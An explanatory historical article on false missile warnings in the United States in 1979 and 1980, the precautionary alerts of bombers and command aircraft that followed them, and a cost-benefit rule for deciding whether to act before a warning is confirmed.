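# Precautionary military alerts during false missile warnings, and their own risk of escalation

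## What happens when a warning system reports a missile attack?

A precautionary action is a reversible military step that commanders take to protect their forces, or their own means of command, while a warning of attack is still unconfirmed. For example, bomber crews run to their aircraft and start the engines, or a flying headquarters takes off. During the Cold War, the United States made such steps routine for its nuclear forces, and it took several of them in response to false warnings in 1979 and 1980. Commanders act this early because a missile may land before anyone has worked out whether the report is true. However, an adversary may notice the movement and mistake it for preparation to strike.

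Who takes precautionary steps, and on what evidence, depends on the design of the warning system. The American system of about 1980 is unusually easy to study because its failures prompted official inquiries and the government has since declassified many official memoranda from the time.

### Sensors, computers and command posts

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) divides the system into sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication links that analyse and distribute the data, and command posts where officers judge what the data mean. Hart and Goldwater were senators whom the chairman of the Armed Services Committee had asked to investigate.

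The earliest report of a real attack would come from the warning system's three satellites. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put them about 21,000 nautical miles above the earth. An orbit at that height takes a day, so each satellite stayed over the same spot and could monitor most of a hemisphere, including the areas from which Soviet missiles would be launched. Their sensors detected infrared radiation from burning rocket motors.

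Ground radars came next. They covered only the corridors along which missiles would approach, so they gave less warning. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, would detect land-based missiles several minutes after launch. Two newer radars called PAVE PAWS, in Massachusetts and California, were meant to detect missiles launched from submarines off either coast. A radar in North Dakota could detect land-based missiles only near the end of their flight.

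The Defense Department required data from two different parts of this system to detect and confirm an attack, a policy known as "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects moving along a track, so whatever causes a false reading in one will probably not cause one in the other at the same time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that in 1960 the Greenland radar picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have detected no launch, but the United States did not yet have a working system of them. Infrared sensors can also produce false warnings because other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a rocket plume, and operators cannot reduce the sensitivity very far without risking a missed launch.

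The order in which the sensors report is another check. In June 1978, a computer mistake caused the North Dakota radar system, and no other, to indicate an attack. Colonel William Odom (1978) noted in *Daily Report Item*, a memorandum to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that a real attack had been very unlikely from the start because this radar came near the end of the warning sequence. Other sensors should already have detected missiles that far into their flight.

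Four command posts received the warnings. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses whether North America is under attack, worked inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had its post near Omaha, Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon linked the military to the president, and an alternate centre under a mountain in Maryland stood ready to replace it. NORAD's commander had the main responsibility for confirmation, which means judging from independent sensors and responsible officers whether a warning is true or false. SAC would carry out much of any response. Hart and Goldwater asked several officials whether one command should do both jobs, and none thought so.

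Data reached these posts by two routes. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD also processed the data on its own computers and sent the result to the other three. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any attack by submarine missiles, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. For the remaining radars, including those in Greenland, Alaska and England, the other three posts received only NORAD's processed data.

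A fault in the last link, between NORAD's computers and the other posts, could put missiles on SAC's screen while the direct sensor display stayed empty. NORAD's staff would see nothing wrong. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, explained that information reached NORAD's display by another route. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD could not then see what it was transmitting to everyone else. NORAD continuously tested its lines with a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed circuit changed some of those zeros to twos, causing the false warnings of June 1980.

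### The three conferences

When the data were ambiguous or showed any sign of a threat, the four posts held a telephone conference. The procedure had three levels.

The first, the Missile Display Conference, connected the duty officers at the four posts so they could evaluate what the sensors had detected. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, more than four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers convened another 78 in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to examine detections of possible threats to North America. The conference ended once NORAD's commander had judged whether there was a threat.

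If he thought a threat possible, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to determine the nature of the threat and direct the first steps to protect the forces. Hart and Goldwater listed four such conferences that took place in 1979 and the first half of 1980. A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile in October 1979, simulated attack data got into NORAD's computers that November, and the failed circuit caused the conference of 3 June 1980. The other conference, in March 1980, was called after Soviet submarines fired four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to Brzezinski that the "fan" of places where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The General Accounting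 Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) adds a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, but the Defense Department's memorandum records only a Missile Display Conference that day.

These calls were short. The one in June 1978 lasted from 4:42 to 4:49 in the afternoon. Odom (1979) described the October 1979 call in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, written a few hours after it woke him at four in the morning. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened to NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The duty officer considered another call to bring in Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time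 of impact was passing. Odom remarked afterwards that the White House switchboard could have connected the president at once, but that the data were too uncertain for any confident decision.

Convening a Threat Assessment Conference could be enough to set aircraft moving. In June 1980, the Pacific Command responded to such a conference by launching its airborne command post, an aircraft from which officers can command forces if headquarters are destroyed.

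The third level, the Missile Attack Conference, would bring in all the senior officials, including the president. As of October 1980, no one had convened a real one. The Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense, Harold Brown, developed a secret programme called Ivory Item to simulate the procedure, and President Carter was invited to the exercise of 6 October 1977, according to the National Security Archive.

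SAC did not wait for the second conference to take precautions. Until June 1980 its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of missile attack, and the Department of Defense told Carter that SAC did so even when it knew the data were ambiguous. According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), even some Soviet test launches might persist long enough for SAC to call out crews or start engines. An Air Force officer wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in the mid-1980s that no significant action followed a satellite detection until a second source had verified it, unless the evidence from the first was early and substantial. Either he did not count starting engines as significant or he was describing the tighter procedures that followed the 1980 alarms. In 1980, SAC could take precautions on less evidence than the two-sensor rule required for confirmation.

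### How much time there was

A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine could arrive in 15 minutes or less, and Hamre and colleagues thought that coastal targets such as Washington might have less than that. Early-warning radars alone gave only about 15 minutes' notice of a land-based attack. Satellites raised that to between 25 and 30 minutes, but they could add little warning of a submarine attack because the missile's flight was so short. In the time available, officers had to evaluate the report, alert the forces, brief the president and transmit his orders. Robert Gates, then on the National Security Council staff, later estimated that the president himself would have three to seven minutes, in a passage that the National Security Archive reprints.

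These minutes mattered much more to some nuclear forces than to others. Submarines at sea were likely to stay safe for another decade, with or without warning. Land-based missiles stood in blast-resistant silos, though by 1981 analysts had begun to doubt that the silos would protect them from more accurate Soviet warheads. Bombers on the ground had no such protection, and because their bases were at fixed, known locations, they could survive only by taking off before the warheads arrived.

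SAC had built its bomber posture around this problem. From October 1957 it kept part of the force on ground alert, with armed aircraft parked near their crews. Crews were to be ready to take off within 15 minutes, according to SAC's official history of the alert (Strategic Air Command, 1991). The share of aircraft on alert rose from 11 percent in the first year to one-third in 1960 and one-half in July 1961. For some years SAC also flew armed bombers around the clock, but by 1980 it relied on warning and kept them on the ground. A 15-minute standard leaves very little margin against a missile that arrives in 15 minutes or less. Even a bomber that took off in time might not escape. The Congressional Research Service (1981) warned that Soviet submarine missiles with multiple warheads could cover the airfields to which bombers dispersed and saturate their escape routes.

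Command aircraft were in a similar position. The fixed command network offered an attacker few targets. Hamre and colleagues counted 13 missile-warning radar sites, three national command centres (one of them an aircraft) and 15 command posts for the nuclear commanders. After the first impacts, much of the surviving command system would be aircraft that had taken off in time. SAC kept one airborne command post, nicknamed Looking Glass, flying continuously from February 1961, with a general aboard who could take over the force if the headquarters at Omaha was lost. Most of the others waited on the ground because keeping them airborne cost too much. Those on the ground included the Pacific Command's aircraft, Blue Eagle, and the president's, a converted Boeing 747 near Washington called the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, or NEACP.

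In the mid-1980s NORAD kept two fighter interceptors on alert at each of 31 sites to defend against bombers and cruise missiles. The fighters could not stop a ballistic missile in flight, so launching them on a missile warning makes sense mainly as a precaution against bombers that might also be coming.

### A precaution is not an order to retaliate

None of these steps releases a nuclear weapon. Only the president could order that, through a coded message whose format let the crews verify that it was authorized. Brown assured Carter that the measures of June 1980 were not "even the beginning of a retaliatory attack". Hart and Goldwater agreed, noting that a bomber with its engines running could not be sent on an attack mission without many further steps, all under senior civilian and military control.

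A bomber can take off without crossing that line. In 1958 the Air Force proposed a "Fail Safe" procedure in which crews would be told before take-off to turn for home at a set point on the route unless they received the word to continue. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* presented this as a way to launch the alert force with assurance that it would not go on to its targets without specific instructions.

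A country cannot launch missiles as a precaution, because it cannot recall them. In a study from around 1960 described by the National Security Archive (2019), government analysts already doubted that the United States would ever permit the launch of an "irrecallable" missile solely on information from a warning system. By 1979 the war plan nevertheless included a retaliatory option called launch under attack, in which the president would fire land-based missiles after warning systems detected an attack but before the first warhead landed.

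Different people were also responsible for the two kinds of decision. The 1958 memorandum included a complaint that the Air Force lacked the authority to launch its alert bombers. By 1980 Hart and Goldwater considered it obvious that SAC's commander must be able to take "modest steps" to protect his aircraft without waiting for civilian approval. On 3 June 1980 SAC ordered its crews to their bombers less than two minutes after the first false missiles appeared on its screen.

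## What did US forces do during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

US forces took precautionary actions in four of the eight false warnings between October 1979 and June 1980 that left a usable record. In November 1979 fighters and the president's command aircraft took off, but the best evidence is that bomber crews took no action. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines on two days, and no fighters moved. One aircraft took off from Hawaii that June, after NORAD had already reported that there was no threat.

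Most of the evidence comes from memoranda that officials wrote within days of each event. The memoranda were secret and usually meant for President Carter or his staff, so the officials had less reason to play things down than they had with reporters. But several of them were defending a system they were responsible for.

### 3 October 1979: one radar and no recorded reaction

US forces do not seem to have moved in response to the radar report that woke Odom at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive, a radar station at Mount Hebo in Oregon had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile. The duty officer at the NMCC decided against calling a higher-level conference, though Odom thought the rules had required one.

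Odom mentioned no aircraft or crews in his memorandum, and Hart and Goldwater listed no action for that night. This is weak evidence that no crews responded, because SAC then had instructions to alert its crews on any indication of attack, and Odom might not have heard about an alert. He recalled that the North Dakota radar had reported a track with "high confidence" a few weeks earlier. That object had also been falling out of orbit.

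### 9 November 1979: fighters and the president's aircraft take off

The next false warning was much more convincing. A simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live display, and the system automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, noted that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, unlike earlier false warnings operators had seen. NORAD spent about four months investigating and could not reproduce the fault. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

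Brown's report to Carter survives with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Odom's note passing it to Brzezinski. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The deputy director for operations at the NMCC called a Threat Assessment Conference at the same time. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed that the data on their direct lines from the sensors did not match the display. NORAD's staff began to see the same problem after about a minute. Their screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had reported no launches.

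Aircraft took off even though the conference judged the attack spurious "in less than six minutes" and the officers decided they did not need a Missile Attack Conference. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, according to the National Security Archive.

NORAD launched fighters from the United States and Canada. Sources disagree about whether there were 10 or 12, but 10 is better supported. The next day, the Pentagon told British diplomats that two fighters had come from Oregon, two from Michigan and six from British Columbia (Ministry of Defence, 1979). *Second false 'alert'*, an NZPA-Reuter news report from June 1980, also gives 10 American and Canadian aircraft, from three bases. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives "at least 10".

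The Press' *Cable Briefs* (1979) gives the higher number in its report of a late November briefing by the Pentagon spokesman Thomas Ross. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, also referred to "a dozen planes" in a memorandum released by the National Security Archive, but he was probably rounding. The report of Ross's briefing is harder to dismiss because he spoke after the Pentagon had finished its investigation. But only the figure of ten comes with a list of bases, and the Pentagon used it again seven months later.

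NEACP, the president's airborne command post, also took off, leaving Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without the president or the secretary of defense aboard. Brown did not tell Carter who had ordered the launch. He conceded that "mistakes were made", and his staff were already reviewing the procedures for launching fighters and command aircraft. In the same report, he suggested telling Congress and the media that the incident had been "completely contained within the command and control community", even though ten fighters had taken off.

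In late November the State Department also gave NATO representatives a muddled account, saying that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose history of these incidents the National Security Archive draws on, found that there had been no earlier alert.

The Pentagon also told the British that, to its knowledge, no forces in Europe had been involved. In fact, the Royal Air Force had declared "cockpit readiness" for Phantom fighters on ten-minute standby. The Ministry of Defence called this precautionary and said technicians had diagnosed the fault before any crew reached a cockpit. Staff at Fylingdales, the early-warning radar station in England, had doubted the warning within seconds because their screens were clear and they knew that NORAD had just been running an exercise with frequent changes to its displays.

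### Did bomber and missile crews go on alert that day?

The most serious conflict among accounts of 9 November 1979 is over which US forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), in the magazine Arms Control Today, says US bomber and missile forces went on "full alert". Forden says only that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of a massive attack and that the whole continental fighter force went on alert. He doesn't mention bomber crews until his account of June 1980.

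Brown's report contradicts the broadest version. He told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered "increased alert" measures for any nuclear force, and he repeated this in his suggested answers for Congress and the media.

Brown's account is more reliable. He wrote it within two weeks, in a top-secret report to the president, and he admitted actions that embarrassed him. SAC or the White House staff could easily have caught a false statement about the bombers. Forden's claim about the launch centres may also be true, because a crew can receive a warning message without any change in its missiles' readiness. Later writers may have mistakenly attributed the bombers' well-documented reaction in June 1980 to the November 1979 alarm.

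A display of hundreds of missiles certainly met the standing condition for SAC's duty officer to alert the bomber crews, yet Brown's report does not mention an alert. Either the officer noticed that the sensors contradicted the display soon enough to hold back, as Brown's timings would allow, or SAC did something that did not reach Brown's report. The first explanation is simpler, but in June 1980 SAC started engines on much less convincing data.

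The sources also differ over how long the warning lasted. According to a headline on a 2020 National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on its screens that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but reports that NORAD was then confident that no strategic attack was under way. It adds that the test data had been going out for three minutes.

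The foundation's version must be right, because officers should have convened a Missile Attack Conference if NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, and they did not. The headline is probably missing the word "no". Brown's figure of six minutes still differs slightly from the foundation's eight, but Brown may have counted to the conference's judgement and the foundation to NORAD's formal statement.

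### March 1980: two test errors and a real launch

Simulated data entered the warning system twice more in March 1980, but this time US forces took no action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, a simulation at a radar station that was not yet in service produced a target that the computer treated as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test, which sent test data out as genuine.

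Each error led to a Missile Display Conference, and NORAD dismissed both warnings quickly. Conditions were very different from those in November. A general was monitoring each test. Before the second, all users had received 72 hours' notice, and they were already on a shared telephone line when the false data arrived. The people who might have launched aircraft knew that a test was under way.

The command posts had no such preparation on the night of 14 March. The missiles were real this time, fired in the Soviet training launch that seemed to threaten North America. According to the times Odom recorded, SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. At 9:32 the NMCC convened a Threat Assessment Conference and NEACP began to roll. The conference ended five minutes later, after officers determined that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

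SAC therefore changed its readiness two minutes before the conference that was supposed to direct the first protective steps. Odom did not say what the change involved, who ordered it, or when it was cancelled. SAC may have sent crews to their aircraft, as it did in June. Nothing in his memorandum suggests that NEACP took off.

Odom joined the call within a minute. He thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but considered it prudent given what he heard on the line. He mentioned two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four. Their count is probably more accurate, because Odom was writing the next day, partly from what he had heard on the call. They also give a different date, 15 March, most likely because the military clock was set to Greenwich time, by which it was already past midnight.

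### 28 May and 3 June 1980: the bombers start their engines

The faulty circuit at NORAD first caused a false warning on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the display at the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers vanished after about six seconds. The Department of Defense told Carter that nobody took any action because the display had been so brief. NORAD began a technical investigation, but it had not found the fault when false missiles appeared again six days later.

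*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper by a NORAD captain, includes a log for 3 June. Its clock times differ from those in other accounts, but the intervals between its entries closely match the figures Brown gave Carter. Timing events from the first false missiles is therefore safer than relying on clock times.

That first display appeared at SAC at about 2:26 in the morning, Washington time. It showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later the number jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense. No other command post was showing an attack. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose staff said they had no indication of any launch. Hart and Goldwater do not say when this call took place, so it is unclear whether SAC's senior controller knew the answer when he acted.

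He sounded the alarm about two minutes after the first display. The fullest description of his order is in a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the secretary of defense on 5 June, after Carter had read it. The alarm sent all of SAC's alert crews to their aircraft to start engines and wait for instructions. These crews flew the bombers, the tankers that would refuel them, and the aircraft that would take over command after an attack.

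The display then cleared, and NORAD reported that its sensors had found nothing. A few minutes after the episode began, SAC's commander-in-chief told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. The bombers never taxied.

The false warnings continued because the circuit kept failing. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, apparently detected by the early-warning radars in the north. After twelve minutes, the NMCC's display began to show 200, and its duty officer convened a Missile Display Conference about two minutes later. Soon afterwards, a display showed 220 land-based missiles that had already landed, according to the data, which could be recognized as false without checking satellites.

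By this time no one at the command posts seems to have believed the numbers. Brown told Carter that the appropriate people had recognized the false warning within two or three minutes. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that they disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the missiles did not appear in any sequence that a real attack would follow, and each post was seeing something different. In Budura's log, NORAD's judgement that the data were false comes immediately after the start of the display conference, well before the next conference began.

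### NEACP stops on the runway and Blue Eagle flies

Two command aircraft were also moving. At Andrews, NEACP's crew received word of a possible attack by large numbers of submarine-launched missiles and automatically began preparing for an emergency take-off. By the time the aircraft had taxied into position, the missiles had disappeared from the NMCC's consoles, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold in position.

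Brzezinski's fact sheet does not give times for these events. The crew may have been reacting to SAC's first display, or to the second wave, when the NMCC's own screen first showed 200 missiles in the twelfth minute. In either case, the officer who stopped the aircraft could see that there was no longer a reason to launch it.

About 25 minutes after the first false display, the NMCC's duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference was also the signal for the Pacific Command to protect its means of command, so the crew of its aircraft, Blue Eagle, prepared for take-off. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but nobody held the aircraft and it took off.

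Budura's log reverses the last two steps, with Blue Eagle launching in the 26th minute and NORAD's formal statement following two or three minutes later. The log's launch time may be when the crew received the order. In either version, Blue Eagle took off after NORAD had reported no threat, because NORAD had been reporting clear sensors since the first few minutes.

Officials also gave different reasons for the launch. The fact sheet of 5 June attributes it to the missile indications. Two days later the Department of Defense told Carter that Blue Eagle had launched "because a Threat Assessment Conference had been convened". The second explanation fits the timing better. False missiles had been appearing on one screen or another for much of the previous 25 minutes without triggering a launch, and the aircraft took off almost as soon as the conference began. The National Security Archive still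 described the reasons as "mysterious" in 2012, but the procedure explains how a call meant to end an alarm launched an aircraft. Blue Eagle stayed in the air for several hours.

In the 28th minute, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported indications of submarine missiles. The log contains no explanation for the error. The Threat Assessment Conference ended after 32 minutes. SAC ended its alert a minute later, and the bomber crews went back to their barracks. Odom described listening in as "eerie", according to a National Security Archive headline.

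NORAD's fighters took no part in the June response. According to the log, nobody notified the alert aircraft. The Archive took this as a sign that NORAD had learned from November, and it may have. The location of the fault could also explain the difference. In November the false attack appeared on NORAD's own screens, but in June the fault was on the lines to the other posts, so NORAD saw no attack.

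The missile crews' actions are less clear. According to Forden, Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings on 3 June. The National Security Archive says the New York Times reported two weeks later that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had been informed. The accounts that Carter received mention none of this. They do list the bombers, tankers and command aircraft in some detail, so the omission is evidence against any substantial change to the missile force, though the crews may still have received a message.

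### 6 June 1980: SAC does it again

After 3 June, NORAD's engineers left the suspect equipment running in the same configuration so that the error would recur and they could trace it. They had also installed a program to catch false messages before anyone acted on them. The error recurred three days later, at about 3:38 in the afternoon by Hart and Goldwater's account, but the program did not catch it.

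SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the NMCC's display showed six and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC sounded its alarm two minutes later, as it had on 3 June, and crews again ran to their aircraft and started engines. SAC's controller was reacting to a display that was known to have shown a false attack earlier that week. According to the fact sheet of 5 June, SAC, the NMCC and NORAD were also supposed to keep a special telephone connection open so that any of them could override false computer data immediately.

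The NMCC responded with more restraint than before. It convened a Missile Display Conference in the same minute as SAC's alarm. About a minute and a half later, NORAD said it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false missiles appeared. No one raised the conference to the next level, so nothing prompted the Pacific Command to launch its aircraft. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, notes that NEACP did not move either.

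SAC took longer to stand down. According to Budura's log, false numbers kept appearing until the 14th minute. SAC ended its alert in the 17th minute, thirteen minutes after the conference finished. By then the crews had shut down their engines but still had orders to stay in their aircraft.

These intervals help explain why press reports make both June alerts sound shorter than they were. NZPA-Reuter reported that each lasted three minutes before other sources showed it to be false, which is close to Brown's estimate of how long officers took to recognize the error. SAC took 33 minutes to end its precautions in one alert and 17 in the other.

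In an automatically scanned version of the same report, "some 852 bombers" were ready for take-off on 6 June. This is almost certainly a misreading of "some B52 bombers", a reference to SAC's main heavy bomber, the B-52. Later in the report, a Pentagon spokesman mentions only "some" aircraft starting their engines, and the White House memorandum refers to "some SAC crews" responding. None of the official accounts gives a number.

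### When was Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call?

In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates recounted the best-known story about these alarms, which he had heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling the president, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, reckoning that everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

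In 2012 the Archive dated this call to 9 November 1979, and many retellings have followed it. UPI (2019) moved the alarm to three in the morning. This cannot be right. The Pentagon's public statement, which the Ministry of Defence copied for the prime minister's office, put the loading of the test tape at 10:50 a.m. in Washington. Forden's "shortly before 9 a.m." is the same time in Colorado. The British letter puts the alarm's arrival in London at 16:08, or 11:08 in Washington. The letter also misdates the event to October, and no one seems to have explained the 18-minute gap, but all three sources place the alarm in the middle of a working morning.

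Documents released later suggest two other possible nights for the call to Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) emphasizes that Odom received a call at about the right hour on 3 October 1979. However, that warning concerned a single missile, and Odom's memorandum shows that nobody brought Brzezinski into the call.

The early morning of 3 June 1980 fits much better. The alarm began at about 2:26 and was still going on just before 3:00. The false counts included 200, 220 and 2,020, close to the numbers in the story. Odom was monitoring the conference, and SAC did send crews to their bombers. Kimball also gives this date for the call.

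The 3 June date for the call to Brzezinski is still an inference. The two accounts of 3 June that Carter received do not mention a call, and Gates was retelling Brzezinski's memory years later. Gates also blamed the false warning on exercise tapes, which was the explanation for the November alarm. Most likely, the call came on 3 June and one of the two men later gave the wrong cause.

The table gives the best-supported version of each event, in Washington time. Minutes run from the first false display.

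| Date | Trigger | Precautionary actions | Who ordered them | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979, 4:00 a.m. | Radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile | None on record | – | Predicted time of impact passed with no second radar report |
| 9 November 1979, about 10:50 a.m. | Simulated attack on live displays | Ten fighters (12 in some accounts) and NEACP took off; no change to nuclear forces, according to Brown | NORAD for the fighters; no name on record for NEACP | Conference judged it false in under 6 minutes |
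| 5 and 6 March 1980 | Test data taken for real data | None | – | NORAD dismissed each warning after a Missile Display Conference began |
| 14 March 1980, 9:30 p.m. | Real Soviet training launch with a misleading track | SAC changed readiness; NEACP began to roll | Not on record | Conference ended after 5 minutes |
| 28 May 1980 | Faulty circuit at NORAD | None | – | Display cleared after 6 seconds |
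| 3 June 1980, about 2:26 a.m. | Same circuit | SAC crews started engines; NEACP taxied and held; Blue Eagle took off | SAC's senior controller for the crews; automatic procedure for NEACP, then a hold order from the senior watch officer; Pacific Command for Blue Eagle | Conference ended at minute 32, SAC's alert at minute 33 |
| 6 June 1980, about 3:38 p.m. | Same circuit | SAC crews started engines | SAC | Conference ended at minute 4, SAC's alert at minute 17 |

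## Why act before a warning is confirmed?

Strategic Air Command (SAC) had to react quickly in June 1980 because it no longer kept armed bombers in the air, where they did not depend on warning. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the warning system was now good enough for bombers to wait at their bases and still escape in time. He said a "necessary consequence" was that SAC had to raise the bombers' alert status on any indication of missiles, however unlikely the cause might look in retrospect.

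Keeping bombers on the ground until a warning came was therefore cheaper from day to day, but it meant occasional false starts. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the drawbacks of keeping them in the air instead. SAC's bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month in the mid-1950s, about 4 percent of the time. Keeping a third of them up continuously would be "extremely expensive", he wrote, because they were built for speed and range rather than endurance. More flights with nuclear weapons aboard would also raise the risk of accidents and worry America's allies.

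### What early action protects

Parked bombers are a tempting target because they cost far more than the missiles that could destroy them. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other support, cost about half a billion dollars over five years. A single Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

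If bomber crews can take off in time, an attacker can no longer count on destroying their planes on the ground. This is why Wohlstetter thought deterrence depended on the forces that would survive a first strike, rather than on the size of the force before it. Most of the benefit of a quick-reaction rule may come in years when nobody attacks, because an enemy who expects the bombers to escape has less reason to attack.

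However, Wohlstetter thought ground alert looked good against bombers, much less good against intercontinental missiles and "not good at all" against missiles from submarines. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was more confident in 1961. He told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, consult the president, send the order and launch all of SAC's alert aircraft, according to the National Security Archive (2019). A missile from a submarine might arrive in less than 15 minutes, though.

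The case for acting immediately is less clear than Brown's account suggests. If the warning is of land-based missiles, many bombers could escape, but there is also time to spend a minute or two checking. If it is of submarine-launched missiles, as on SAC's first display on 3 June 1980, a minute's delay could be fatal, but fewer bombers might escape even if the crews ran to them at once.

### A rule for deciding

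The choice comes down to comparing two expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is true, and *B* the loss that commanders avert by acting if it is. If the warning is false, acting has a direct cost, *c*, such as fuel, wear on the engines and tired crews. It may also alarm the adversary. Let *r* be the added chance of war that results from acting on a false warning, and *W* the loss from that war. Commanders should act if

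*pB* > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *rW*).

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of a real attack that justifies the precaution:

*p* > (*c* + *rW*) / (*B* + *c* + *rW*).

*W*, the loss if acting on a false warning starts a war, should be much larger than *B*, the loss of some bombers and command aircraft that acting on a true warning would have saved. This is because a true warning means war has already begun, while acting on a false one could start a war that would otherwise not have happened.

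Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values in this example are illustrative. *B* is 1, *c* is 0.00001 and *W* is 20, which makes an unnecessary war 20 times as bad as losing the forces on the ground in a war already under way.

| Chance that acting on a false warning leads to war (*r*) | Act if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 33,000 |
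| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 51, or about 2 in 100 |

If there is no risk of provocation, it makes sense to start engines on almost any warning. If the risk is one in a thousand, the chance of a real attack must be nearly 2,000 times as high to justify starting them. In this example, once the risk of provocation, *r*, passes 1 in 2 million, its expected harm exceeds the direct burdens, such as fuel use and crew fatigue. Those burdens therefore matter very little, and the decision depends almost entirely on how an adversary would interpret the precaution.

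In 1958, the U.S. Air Force chief of staff expected future radars to report false targets that nobody could identify at first. An Air Force memorandum said that launching bombers under the "Fail Safe" procedure would put part of the retaliatory force in the air "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". The chief of staff had already instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency from 1 March 1958. The bombers would turn back unless ordered to continue to their targets. In tests, 95 percent of the aircraft had received that order, so he was confident that the procedure would not waste bombers in a real war. This reasoning did not address how Soviet radar operators might interpret the approaching bombers.

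Brown made a better argument that the risk was low. SAC's crews often practised starting their engines, so a Soviet observer would have seen it before. He also pointed out that the June 1980 steps fell "far short" of the airborne alert that SAC had once maintained continuously. Readiness was indeed lower than it had been then, but a sudden increase can be more alarming than a higher level that never varies.

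In his first report to Carter after the June alarms, Brown was determined that repeated false warnings should not, in the words of the Department of Defense memorandum, "cause a real alarm to be ignored". The formula leaves out this risk. A crew that has run to its aircraft for nothing many times may run more slowly, and a controller may start to dismiss displays that deserve attention. If alerts are triggered too easily, they may eventually protect fewer bombers.

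The formula also treats the decision as a single choice, but commanders can act in stages. Starting engines, taxiing and taking off each save some time if the attack is real, and each is more conspicuous than the one before. A commander can apply the rule separately to each step, counting only the minutes it gains and the risk it adds. Starting engines may be worthwhile on evidence that would not justify a take-off. On both days in June 1980, SAC's bombers started their engines but did not taxi or take off.

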